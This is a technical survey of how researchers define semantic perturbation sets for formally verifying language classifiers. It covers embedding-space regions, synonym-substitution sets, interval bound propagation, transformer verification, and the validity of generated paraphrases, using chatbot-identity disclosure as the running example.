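# Semantic perturbation sets for verifying language models: paraphrase regions, learned sets and the embedding gap

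## Why text has no ready-made perturbation set

A semantic perturbation set is the set of inputs assumed, in a verification claim, to mean the same as a given sentence. The idea comes from neural-network verification, a branch of formal methods that produces mathematical proofs about how trained networks behave. Researchers developed these methods mainly on image classifiers, where the corresponding set is easy to write down. Nobody has written one down for text, and much of the work on verifying language models goes into finding a substitute.

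Chatbot disclosure is one use for such a set. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) starts from proposed laws that would require a chatbot to admit to being a machine when a user asks. Users may ask "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?", and some component of the chatbot has to recognise all such phrasings. Testing it on a thousand collected phrasings gives evidence about those thousand, while a proof over a set of inputs would also cover any uncollected phrasings in the set.

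### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a required output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard form for classifiers. The network f assigns an input x₀ to class c, and the input set is D = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}, all points within a small distance ε of x₀. The claim to prove is that, for every x in D, f scores class c at least as high as any other class. If distance means the largest difference in any single coordinate, D is a cube, so each coordinate can move up or down by up to ε, independently of the others.

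D contains infinitely many points, so a program can't try them one by one, and a proof has to use bounds instead. Suppose a simple classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and accepts an input when the score is positive, with x₁ ranging from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The score is lowest at the corner where x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, where it equals 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is positive, so the classifier accepts every point in the rectangle. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses this corner calculation to check the last layer of classifiers that filter toxic prompts. Hidden layers make the problem harder. A typical hidden unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, which bends the function, and with many bends one can no longer read the worst point off the weights.

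A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It reports that the property holds, that it fails (usually with a counterexample), or that the answer is unknown. A complete verifier can in principle settle every case, but the problem is NP-complete and the running time can become prohibitive. An incomplete verifier computes outer bounds on the network's outputs, and when those bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown" for a property that is true, as *FAME* (2026) explains. A proof for one network and one input set is called a certificate. Many papers label a proof "UNSAT" and a failure "SAT" because the verifier's query is a search for a counterexample.

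The person who poses the verification problem chooses the input set. The verifier takes that set as given, and nothing in the proof tests whether it was the right one.

### A cube around an image and a cube around a sentence

For images, a small cube around the original is a reasonable perturbation set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual verification contest that includes a benchmark of small colour photographs with ε = 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level scale on which digital images store brightness. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Unless it is already at an end of the scale, each number can take three stored values inside the cube, so the cube holds up to 3 to the power of 3,072 storable pictures. The cube leaves out many pictures that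 look the same to a person, such as slightly rotated copies, but every picture it contains looks like the original photograph.

Digital images are also discrete, but any point in the cube rounds to a storable image that is also in the cube, and the rounding is invisible to the eye. Text has nothing comparable, and counting changed characters does not help, because "I can come" and "I can't come" differ by two characters and mean opposite things. In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues still described defining a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood for text as an open problem.

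One can try to get around this by first turning sentences into vectors. A sentence encoder E maps a sentence s to a vector E(s), its embedding, which usually has a few hundred coordinates. Training aims to put sentences of similar meaning close together. One could then draw a cube of radius ε around E(s) and proceed as with images.

Almost every point in the cube is the embedding of no sentence, because sentences are finite strings and can be numbered, while the points of a cube are too many to number. This would be tolerable if the cube also contained the paraphrases of s, but Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, a tool for preparing language datasets for verification, argue that it usually does not. When ε is small enough for the proof to succeed, the cube is unlikely to hold any sentence beyond the one at its centre. The certificate then covers a single sentence, an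 outcome they call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". An ordinary test would have covered that sentence with less computation.

Because the property must also hold at the empty points, a verifier can report a failure at a point that no text produces. Such a failure is hard to inspect because a counterexample in embedding space is a list of numbers, which can't be viewed the way an image can. Kezins and colleagues had this problem with three toxicity filters. They fitted boxes around the filters' internal vectors for known toxic prompts, and every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the filter would have let through. They could not convert any such point back into a prompt, and whether a user could type text that produces one remains open.

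### No formal relation of paraphrase

This geometry would be unnecessary if we could define paraphrase as a relation between sentences that a program can decide. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition is universally accepted. The usual definition, given for example in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), is that paraphrases have the same meaning in possibly different words and structures, which leaves "same meaning" undefined.

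*Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) lists a stricter definition, which requires each text to be inferable from the other. *Reluctant Paraphrase* gives another, based on possible worlds, in which two sentences are paraphrases if the situations where one is true are a subset of those where the other is true. This definition is precise and tolerates some loss of detail, but it applies only to declarative sentences. "Are you a robot?" is neither true nor false in any situation, so the definition doesn't cover the inputs that a disclosure law is about.

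If the set only requires approximate equivalence, s can be roughly equivalent to t, and t to u, without s being roughly equivalent to u. A chain of small changes can therefore end far from the original meaning, and someone has to choose where to stop. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) note in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, drawing on earlier literature, that full equivalence usually holds only between practically identical strings, so requiring it would exclude most paraphrases.

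Meaning also depends on who is speaking and when. The title of that paper alludes to an exchange in which one speaker says "That book is mine" and the other replies "That book is yours". The two sentences are paraphrases in this exchange, but would contradict each other if the same speaker said both. A paraphrase relation that accounts for this needs the situation as an extra argument, and an encoder that receives only the sentence lacks this information.

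People also disagree considerably about what counts as a paraphrase. Wegmann and colleagues trained crowd workers for 15 minutes and collected 5,581 judgements on 600 pairs of utterances from American news interviews. Agreement on their three samples was 0.32, 0.23 and 0.19, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one pair, a guest suggests that the money might help and the host replies that it can't hurt. Nine of 20 judges called this a paraphrase. The host could be agreeing or politely expressing doubt, so it is hard to say that either group of judges was wrong.

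Interviews are probably a hard case, but annotators also disagree about plain sentence pairs from a field they know. In *PARADE* (2020), annotators with a background in computer science judged pairs of sentences from that field, and their average agreement with the majority label was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a similar chance-corrected scale. The two figures are not directly comparable, since each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. This disagreement averages out in most uses of paraphrase data, but a proof that quantifies over "all paraphrases" needs a yes or a no for each borderline sentence.

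Even a perfect judge could not produce the set by checking every sentence, because there are infinitely many. R-U-A-Robot, a dataset built around the question "Are you a robot?", contains 6,800 sentences from grammar templates, crowd workers and existing sources, but the next user may well phrase the question in a way that matches none of them. A researcher can instead settle for a list. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies stability only over a finite family of meaning-preserving edits that the user declares. Sets of synonym substitutions take a similar approach. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) restricts its claims to sentences generated from templates. Such claims have a clear scope, but they don't cover variations that nobody thought to include.

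### A small classifier on a large encoder

To cover unlisted sentences, researchers return to embedding space and replace the cube with a region, a continuous set of vectors meant to represent the paraphrases of a sentence. They collect some paraphrases, embed them, and enclose the resulting points in a shape, most often a box with separate lower and upper bounds for each coordinate.

The systems studied nearly always have the same structure. An encoder such as Sentence-BERT maps a sentence s to an embedding E(s), and a much smaller network N maps E(s) to one score per class, for instance "asks whether I am a machine" and "does not". The full system computes N(E(s)), but the encoder is frozen, meaning it is not retrained, and the verifier examines only N.

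The encoder is left out mainly because of its size. According to the ANTONIO paper, the basic version of BERT, the transformer behind Sentence-BERT, has about 110 million parameters, while the best verifier of 2023 could handle a few hundred thousand network nodes. Size is not the only factor, though. Ladner and colleagues list an image network with 138 million parameters among the 2026 benchmarks, although some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Transformers are also hard to verify because their attention mechanism involves more kinds of nonlinear operation than the simple bends described above. The transformers in the contest's image benchmark have two or three layers because its proposers deliberately shrank them to make verification feasible.

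N is small in safeNLP, the language benchmark in the same contest. Each network takes a vector of 30 coordinates, passes it through one hidden layer of 128 units and produces two scores, using about 4,200 parameters in total. The benchmark requires 1,080 proofs, each about one network and one box, with 20 seconds allowed for each. Modern verifiers can easily handle networks of this size. The difficulty now lies in choosing the box and in the encoder, which is some 25,000 times larger than the network and is not covered by the proof.

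### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the embedding gap, using the term in two senses. Mathematically, E has no inverse, since most vectors in a region come from no sentence, so there is no direct way to tell what the region contains. Linguistically, E can place sentences with different meanings so close together that a region around one contains the other. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase for a different problem, the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a neural network with proofs about the conventional program around it.

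Let P(s) be the true set of paraphrases of a sentence s, which nobody can write down, and let R be the region of embedding space used in its place. Ideally, the embedding of a sentence t would lie in R exactly when t belongs to P(s). Sentences that break this rule are either intruders, which are outside P(s) but have embeddings in R, or missed paraphrases, which are in P(s) but have embeddings outside R.

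Casadio and colleagues give an example of an intruder. They had Vicuna, an open chat model, rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" (original spelling), and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing keeps the part about enjoying a chat but drops the question about identity. If its embedding lies in a region certified for the original sentence, N provably classifies both as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine.

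They attribute this to the encoder putting a sentence in the wrong place. That can happen, but when the region is a box around the rephrasings, a faulty paraphrase generator is enough to produce an intruder more directly, because every rephrasing lies inside the box by construction, however good the encoder is.

A certificate for a region that contains an intruder also shows that the network misclassifies the intruder. If N correctly assigns the question about enjoying conversation to the other class, then not every point in the region has the label being verified, and no sound verifier can certify the region. Training N on the worst points of the region, a common way to raise the number of successful proofs, pushes it towards misclassifying the question.

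Missed paraphrases are harder to notice. If "Am I speaking with a person?" falls outside every region, N may still classify it correctly, but the certificate doesn't show whether it does. This is arguably the worse error for a disclosure rule, because an unrecognised question can leave a user deceived, which the law is meant to prevent, while an intruder makes the chatbot announce that it is a machine when nobody asked. The small image cube only misses valid variants, such as the rotated photograph, but a text region can also contain intruders. Researchers can only estimate how many errors of each kind there are from the sentences they have, because an exact count would require P(s).

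## Sets built by substituting words

Before researchers defined regions around whole sentences, they defined semantic perturbation sets by listing the permitted edits. Each word in a sentence gets a short list of substitutes, and the set contains every sentence formed by taking one entry from each list. This avoids having to define paraphrase, and a program can check whether a sentence belongs to the set. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) both presented verification methods for such sets in September 2019.

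### From synonym lists to boxes

Jia and colleagues took up to eight substitutes for each word from a "counter-fitted" vector space, in which synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. They then used a language model to remove any substitute that made the surrounding text much less probable. About half of the words in their 50,000-word vocabulary had no substitutes, but the sets are still enormous. If each of the ten words in "Can you please tell me whether you are a machine?" had four options, counting the word itself, there would be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 variants. The film reviews they used have a median of 10³¹ variants.

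Boxes can enclose all the variants without listing them. The classifier represents each word w by a vector φ(w) of 300 coordinates. The box for a word position has one interval per coordinate, running from the smallest to the largest value among the options for that position. If the four options for "machine" have first coordinates 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the first interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Ten words need ten boxes, or 6,000 numbers in total. These boxes enclose all 1,048,576 variants, because each word's vector lies in the box for its position.

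Most points in such a box don't correspond to any word, so there is an embedding gap here too, but it does less harm than with sentence embeddings. The list defines the set, and the box contains every variant on it, so a proof for the box holds for all of them. The extra points can make a proof fail, but a successful proof still covers every listed variant. Anyone can also read the list and object to an entry.

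Huang and colleagues allowed only a few substitutions per sentence. A box would also contain the sentences in which every word has changed, so they used a convex hull. If x is the sentence's word vectors joined end to end, and u and v are the changes to x from replacing the third and seventh words, then the sentence with both replacements has the vector x + u + v. This is the midpoint between x + 2u and x + 2v. The hull of x and the points twice as far from x as each single substitution, in the same direction, therefore contains every sentence with up to two substitutions. For up to δ substitutions, the factor is δ instead of two. The number of corners stays small while the number of variants grows exponentially, but for δ above 1 the corners lie well beyond any actual synonym, which makes the hull large. Counter-fitted vectors shrink the hull by pulling synonyms together, and using them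 raised the share of sentences that the method could verify by up to 33.2%.

### Interval bound propagation

Both groups used interval bound propagation, which carries lower and upper bounds through the network one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the corner calculation from the previous section gives both ends of the interval. A hidden unit's output never falls as its input rises, so applying the unit to both ends of its input interval gives the ends of its output interval. For a product of two uncertain numbers, the bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. If the worst score in the final interval still gives the right label, every variant gets the right label. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, while trying every variant of the ten-word question would take more than a million runs.

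The bounds are valid but often loose, because the method does not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input x that lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate with depth, and the proof nearly always fails for a network trained in the usual way.

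Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to be easy to verify. They minimized a weighted average of the usual loss on the original text and the upper bound on the loss over all variants, giving the upper bound a weight of 0.8 for the network described below. The boxes start as single points and grow to full size during training. A learned layer also transforms the word vectors before the boxes are drawn, so that the synonyms of a word fit a box better. Without this layer, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

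Their best film-review classifier was a small convolutional network that judges whether a review is positive or negative. They tested it on 1,000 reviews, both with an attack that searches for a variant the network gets wrong and with interval bounds:

| Training method | Correct under attack | Certified correct on all variants |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random variants added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
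| Interval bounds in the loss | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a network classifies correctly in every variant lies between the values in the two columns, so for the last network it is known to within a percentage point. The 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds to compute, while the attack ran for over three hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

Huang and colleagues showed why an attack is a poor substitute for a proof. They applied the same method to typing errors, with up to three per sentence, and also checked every permitted combination by brute force. A network trained on adversarial examples was right on 74.9% of sentences under attack, but on only 25.8% under the brute-force check. The network trained with interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests.

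Those figures are from 2019, and training methods have improved since. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) penalise both the slope and the curvature of the network's response to a substitution, and report certified accuracy up to 23.4% higher than with earlier methods.

### What the lists leave out and let in

Substitution keeps the number of words and their order fixed, so "Are you a robot?" can become "Are you a machine?" but not "You're a robot, aren't you?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", even though a disclosure rule applies equally to those questions. Indirect phrasings, such as "I'd rather talk to a human", differ even more from the original. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude changes of syntax and paraphrases made by translating a sentence to another language and back. Jia and colleagues hoped to add insertions and deletions, and Casadio and colleagues list a method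 from 2020 that certifies against deleted words. Even with these additions, the sets wouldn't cover free rephrasing, so later work turned to sentence-level paraphrase generators.

The lists can be too short even for single words. In its survey of earlier defences, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) objects that most certified methods assume the attacker uses the defender's synonym list, which an attacker doesn't have to do.

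These sets also include words that don't belong. In examples from Jia and colleagues, their attack changes "badly written" to "desperately written", "worst" to "toughest", and "can't wait till this comes out" to "couldn't wait unless this comes out". All of these substitutes passed the language-model filter. The attack selects variants that fool a network, so a typical variant is probably milder, but a certificate has to cover the odd ones too.

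Most of the altered reviews still read as favourable or unfavourable, which is enough for sentiment classification. Jia and colleagues aim only to preserve the label, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. Whether a substitution preserves the label depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues give the example of "good" and "best" in textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "A woman wears her good coat to church" entails "A woman is wearing her good coat". If "best" replaces "good" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, since she may own a better coat. In a film review, the same substitution doesn't change the label. For entailment, a certificate covering both versions would prove that the model gives one of them the wrong label.

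Synonymy in Jia and colleagues' word lists is not transitive, so small changes can add up to a large one, as in the previous section. When they followed the links from neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 words fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Giving all synonyms the same vector could avoid the need for verification, but it would leave the network unable to tell these words apart. Jia and colleagues prevented the drift by fixing each list relative to the original sentence and forbidding a second substitution at the same position.

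### Verifying the transformer itself

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and interval bounds don't work on large ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification algorithm for Transformers. Its regions are small balls around word vectors, with no synonym list. The algorithm bounds each quantity by linear functions of the input instead of constants. This removes the error in the subtraction example, because both hidden units equal x and the algorithm computes x − x = 0.

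Attention is harder to handle because a transformer decides how much one word contributes to the representation of another by multiplying vectors computed from both, and when both words vary, the product is not linear in the input. Bonaert and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with zonotopes, which are images of boxes under linear maps that record which quantities vary together. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), the method limits the number of variables in that record to save time and tightens the bounds using the fact that attention weights sum to one. Casadio and colleagues put the transformers in both studies at around a million parameters. In their ANTONIO paper, they add that Shi and colleagues went no further than three layers and considered BERT too challenging.

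The largest complete transformers with proofs of this kind appear to be those in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). Liu and colleagues improve the bound on products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at most x and at most y. Shi and colleagues always use the same one of these bounds. Any weighted average (1 − α)x + αy is also valid, and Liu and colleagues adjust α for each product until the proof succeeds or the search ends. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and 512 units per layer, and a four-layer TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. On the six-layer models, the largest region they could certify had a radius up to 3.6 times that of the older method.

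Those regions are still narrow because only one word's vector moves, and the changes to its coordinates can total at most ε. A proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within that distance of the original word's. The six-layer model has somewhat under ten million weights, excluding its word vectors, making it roughly a tenth the size of BERT-base.

Several papers from 2026 mention larger models but prove less about them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, certifies the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, one at a time. He doesn't combine the results into a proof about the whole network. He also proves that finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard over boxes, even with only two tokens (the words or word pieces that the model reads), but that a program can find it efficiently for listed substitutions.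 The boxes that made the early methods fast therefore make the exact problem hard here. The advantage of lists doesn't extend to a deep network, because after one layer every vector depends on all the words and there are no separate short lists left.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also works at the scale of GPT-2, but replaces one of the model's mechanisms with a symbolic program and proves properties of the modified model over 1,280 prompts. Its conclusion states that this doesn't verify unmodified GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to paraphrase. It builds regions from sets of five paraphrases and passes them through attention layers, although its tests are on BERT-tiny. In those tests, the paraphrase-based region could separate the behaviour of two attention heads, while a ball of radius 0.002 could not.

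Larger transformers can get a different kind of certificate from randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many random variants of a text and certifies the combined answer. Casadio and colleagues list applications to models with 10⁸ and even 10⁹ parameters. The guarantee can fail with a small probability and applies to the smoothed model, not the original one. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. The causal-intervention paper reports that SAFER, one such method, had to lower accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness.

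Deterministic verifiers still cannot handle a full-size sentence encoder, so most work on paraphrase keeps the encoder frozen. Sentence embeddings would be needed even if verifiers were faster, because a region of word vectors ties each word to its position. To contain both "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", such a region would have to let nearly every word vary freely, and it would then contain many unrelated sentences too. A sentence encoder turns both questions into vectors of the same length, whatever their wording, so a single region can contain both.

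## Producing the paraphrases that define a region

If the program that writes the paraphrases changes a sentence's meaning, the resulting variant still lies inside the box that forms the region. It also widens the box in each coordinate where it lies outside the range of the other variants, so the box includes more of the surrounding space. Generated sets, unlike synonym lists, are too large to read through. Casadio and colleagues produced about 44,000 variants of questions about a chatbot's identity and 15,500 variants of medical questions.

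### Typing errors, word edits and rewritten sentences

Four generators produced the paraphrases, and two of them follow fixed rules that imitate typing mistakes. Character noise inserts, deletes, swaps or doubles a letter, or replaces it with a neighbour on the keyboard. For example, "Are you a robot?" becomes "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a ronot?"

Word edits delete, repeat or reorder words, change a verb's number or tense, or flip a negation. They can turn "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" or "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" Negation is a strange choice for a set of sentences with the same meaning, because "you are a chatbot" and "you are not a chatbot" are opposites. This question still keeps its label, because the user wants to know whether they are talking to a machine. Like the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, the edits are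 meant to preserve the label rather than the meaning. Casadio and colleagues left negation out for the medical questions, where it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

The other two generators rewrite whole sentences. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of related sentences, is a counterfactual generator. It makes controlled changes to a sentence so that researchers can see how a model reacts, and these changes may well alter the meaning. After a first round of experiments, the team replaced it with Vicuna-13b. They prompted it with "Rephrase this sentence 5 times" followed by the sentence, and did not tell it to keep the meaning. One of their examples turns "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which no longer fits a short illness such as a cold.

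For each original sentence, the later experiments use five variants with character noise, six with word edits and up to five rephrasings.

### What two annotators found

Casadio and colleagues then checked a sample by hand. They drew ten variants for each kind of rule-based edit and 50 Vicuna rephrasings for each dataset, 290 original-variant pairs in all. Two annotators scored every pair for similarity of meaning, from 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same), and for grammar, from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the variant still had the right label, with "unsure" as a third option. The sample did not include Polyjuice, so the evaluation did not measure how many of its variants were valid.

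Each cell below gives the first annotator's figure, then the second's:

| Variants | Pairs | Meaning scored 3 or 4 | Perfect grammar | Label lost | Unsure about label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identity, rule-based | 110 | 86% / 84% | 57% / 8% | 0.9% / 4.5% | 11% / 10% |
| Chatbot identity, Vicuna | 50 | 74% / 76% | 96% / 98% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical, rule-based | 80 | 96% / 80% | 60% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2.5% |
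| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 74% / 70% | 100% / 94% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

The rules damage the grammar but rarely change the label. Vicuna writes almost flawless English, but on the chatbot data one annotator judged that 10 of its 50 rephrasings no longer belonged to the class, and the other judged that 12 didn't. The sample is small, so a count of 10 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%.

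Even an error rate in the middle of that range, one in five, is a problem when a region encloses five rephrasings. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two-thirds of the regions would contain at least one wrong sentence. Errors probably cluster on the originals that are hard to rephrase. But even if each region's rephrasings were either all right or all wrong, a fifth of the regions would be affected.

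The two annotators also disagreed about which variants had failed. Their agreement on the label, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.29, where 1 means identical scores. It was 0.43 for grammar, partly because only one of them counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar. Agreement on meaning was moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69.

The figure of 0.29 may make the disagreement look worse than it was. Most variants got a "yes" from both annotators, and when scores barely vary, a correlation can be low even if the annotators mostly agree. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to the wording of prompts, mentions the same problem with its own paraphrase ratings. The coding may also have distorted the result. "Yes" was 1, "no" was 2 and "unsure" was 3, so a correlation computed on these numbers treats "yes" against "unsure" as a bigger disagreement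 than "yes" against "no".

Still, the two annotators' 10 and 12 rejections could cover largely the same sentences or entirely different ones, so between 12 and 22 of the 50 chatbot rephrasings were rejected by at least one annotator. Regions built from each annotator's accepted sentences could differ, and a certificate for one wouldn't automatically hold for the other. Dropping every sentence that either annotator rejects would give a cleaner set, but it could remove up to 44% of the rephrasings, including borderline questions that a disclosure rule might cover. Calling such a set correct therefore makes little sense without stating whose judgement counts and how split votes are handled.

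### How the rephrasings go wrong

Changing a single word can make a paraphrase lose its original's label. One original in the chatbot data asks whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the variant changes this to "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators scored the two as close in meaning, but both said that the variant had lost the label, since changing "you" to "it" means the question is no longer about the chatbot.

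Casadio and colleagues also collected typical failures by Vicuna in rephrasing medical questions. In some, the model added content. For example, a user asked why they get a bad headache when they don't eat enough, and one rephrasing began "Headaches can be triggered by low blood sugar caused by skipping meals". The user had not mentioned blood sugar, so the rephrasing adds a diagnosis to the question.

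In other rephrasings, an expression was taken literally. "Where did my period go??" was rephrased as "I seem to have misplaced my period", followed by a request for help finding it. This omits the worry about a missed period, which is the point of the question.

A third kind of failure comes from replacing words one at a time. Vicuna paraphrased "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" as "Do you have a good chance of kicking the bucket while snoozing?", and "Hair loss!" became "Baldness is upon thee!" Each substitution in the first example is defensible, but nobody would write the whole sentence to a medical chatbot.

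Most of these variants are still recognisably medical, which helps explain why so few in the table lost their label. More would lose it if the filter also had to grade how serious a question is, because an invented symptom or cause can change the grade.

### Filtering by similarity and by shared words

An obvious remedy is to discard bad variants automatically. Casadio and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept a variant only if its similarity to the original was above 0.6, and repeated the test with three encoders: a small Sentence-BERT model with 22 million parameters and two larger ones based on GPT. These are the pass rates for the classes around which they drew regions:

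| Variants | Sentence-BERT, 22 million | GPT-based, 1.3 billion | GPT-based, 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identity, character noise | 87.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Chatbot identity, word edits | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Chatbot identity, Vicuna | 67.0% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Medical, character noise | 96.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Medical, word edits | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 92.1% | 90.7% | 92.6% |

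The filter is strictest with Vicuna's rephrasings of chatbot questions, where the annotators also found most of the lost labels. That is encouraging, but the filter also accepts nearly all the word edits to chatbot questions, including negations, and with the smallest encoder it rejects one in eight sentences whose only change is a typing error. On the medical data, it accepts over 90% of Vicuna's rephrasings, although the annotators scored only 74% and 70% of their sample as close in meaning.

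Only about 12.5% of word edits pass for questions in the negative chatbot class, which don't ask about identity, and the figure is almost the same for all three encoders. The paper doesn't explain this low rate. The same edits pass at about 99% everywhere else, so an error in matching variants to originals seems a more likely cause than anything about the language. No regions depend on this class, but it supplies sentences for testing them.

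A more serious problem is that the filter is circular, because it uses the same encoder that defines the region. If the encoder wrongly places an unrelated sentence close to s, the filter keeps that sentence and the box includes it. If the encoder places a true paraphrase far from s, the filter discards it and the box leaves it out. Filtering removes outliers, and it shrank the boxes by several orders of magnitude, which makes proofs easier, but it can't show that the remaining sentences mean the same as s. A second encoder would be a better check, though only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

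Word overlap can be measured without an encoder. The standard measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words two sentences share and divides by the length of the variant (precision) or of the original (recall). "Are you not a robot?" contains all four words of "Are you a robot?", so its recall is 1. "Am I speaking with a person?" shares only "a", so its recall is 0.25, even though it is the better paraphrase. Casadio and colleagues calculated these scores before and after cosine filtering but didn't filter by them, and they note that a low score need not mean a bad paraphrase. For chatbot questions, the average recall of Vicuna's output rose from 0.28 to 0.64 after filtering with the smallest encoder. They suspect that the cosine filter mainly removed paraphrases shorter than the original.

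Other researchers do filter by overlap. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter with an upper limit that removes near-copies, which add no variety, and a lower limit that removes sentences so different that their meaning has probably changed. This filter suits training data for translation. When defining a region, however, the lower limit would remove "Am I speaking with a person?", and including such questions was the reason for moving from synonym lists to sentence embeddings.

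### Newer models as writers and judges

Vicuna dates from 2023, and newer models write much better paraphrases, especially with a more careful prompt. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also requests five versions, but with instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 reworded chatbot answers with as little overlap with the originals as possible. A manual check found 39 of 40 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators compared 328 rephrased instructions with their originals and found some errors in word choice, but none that altered the required action or goal.

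Generated paraphrases still contain small errors. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 in which 13 changed a number and six stopped mid-sentence. If the error rate were 2% and each region had five independent paraphrases, about one region in ten would still contain a bad sentence. None of these audits used questions about chatbot identity, where it is unusually hard to decide which questions belong to the class.

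Language models can also judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and on ordinary paraphrases they mostly agree with people. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o found only five failures among 2,400 samples, and its scores matched the human reference exactly in 83% of cases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, a filter removed those that shared too many words with the original, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the meaning was the same. A separate model then tested whether the original and the paraphrase each followed from the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result for 92.4% of school mathematics problems and up to 98.0% of other questions.

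Requiring a second judge to agree raised the figure for mathematics to about 97.7%. The average number of paraphrases kept per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3 when the second judge was GPT-5, and to 4.4 when it was GPT-5.4-mini. The two models, both from the same company, thus differed considerably in which rewordings of a school problem they accepted as paraphrases, much as the two human annotators did for the chatbot questions.

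Using one model to both write and judge paraphrases creates a circularity similar to that of the cosine filter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models favour their own outputs. The paper examines sets of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, and reports that these sets become easier for language models when a model replaces the human check. A region built this way could similarly lack the phrasings that models handle poorly.

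Judges and filters also reject good paraphrases. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes, people accepted over 90% of the paraphrases that had passed automatic filters, but also many of those that the filters had discarded. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) compares two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. The newer model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the older one had accepted. But measured against the newer model, the older one had a false-negative rate of 8% to 52%, depending on the texts. Wrong rejections are harmless in training data, where more paraphrases are easy to get, but they cause a region to miss valid paraphrases.

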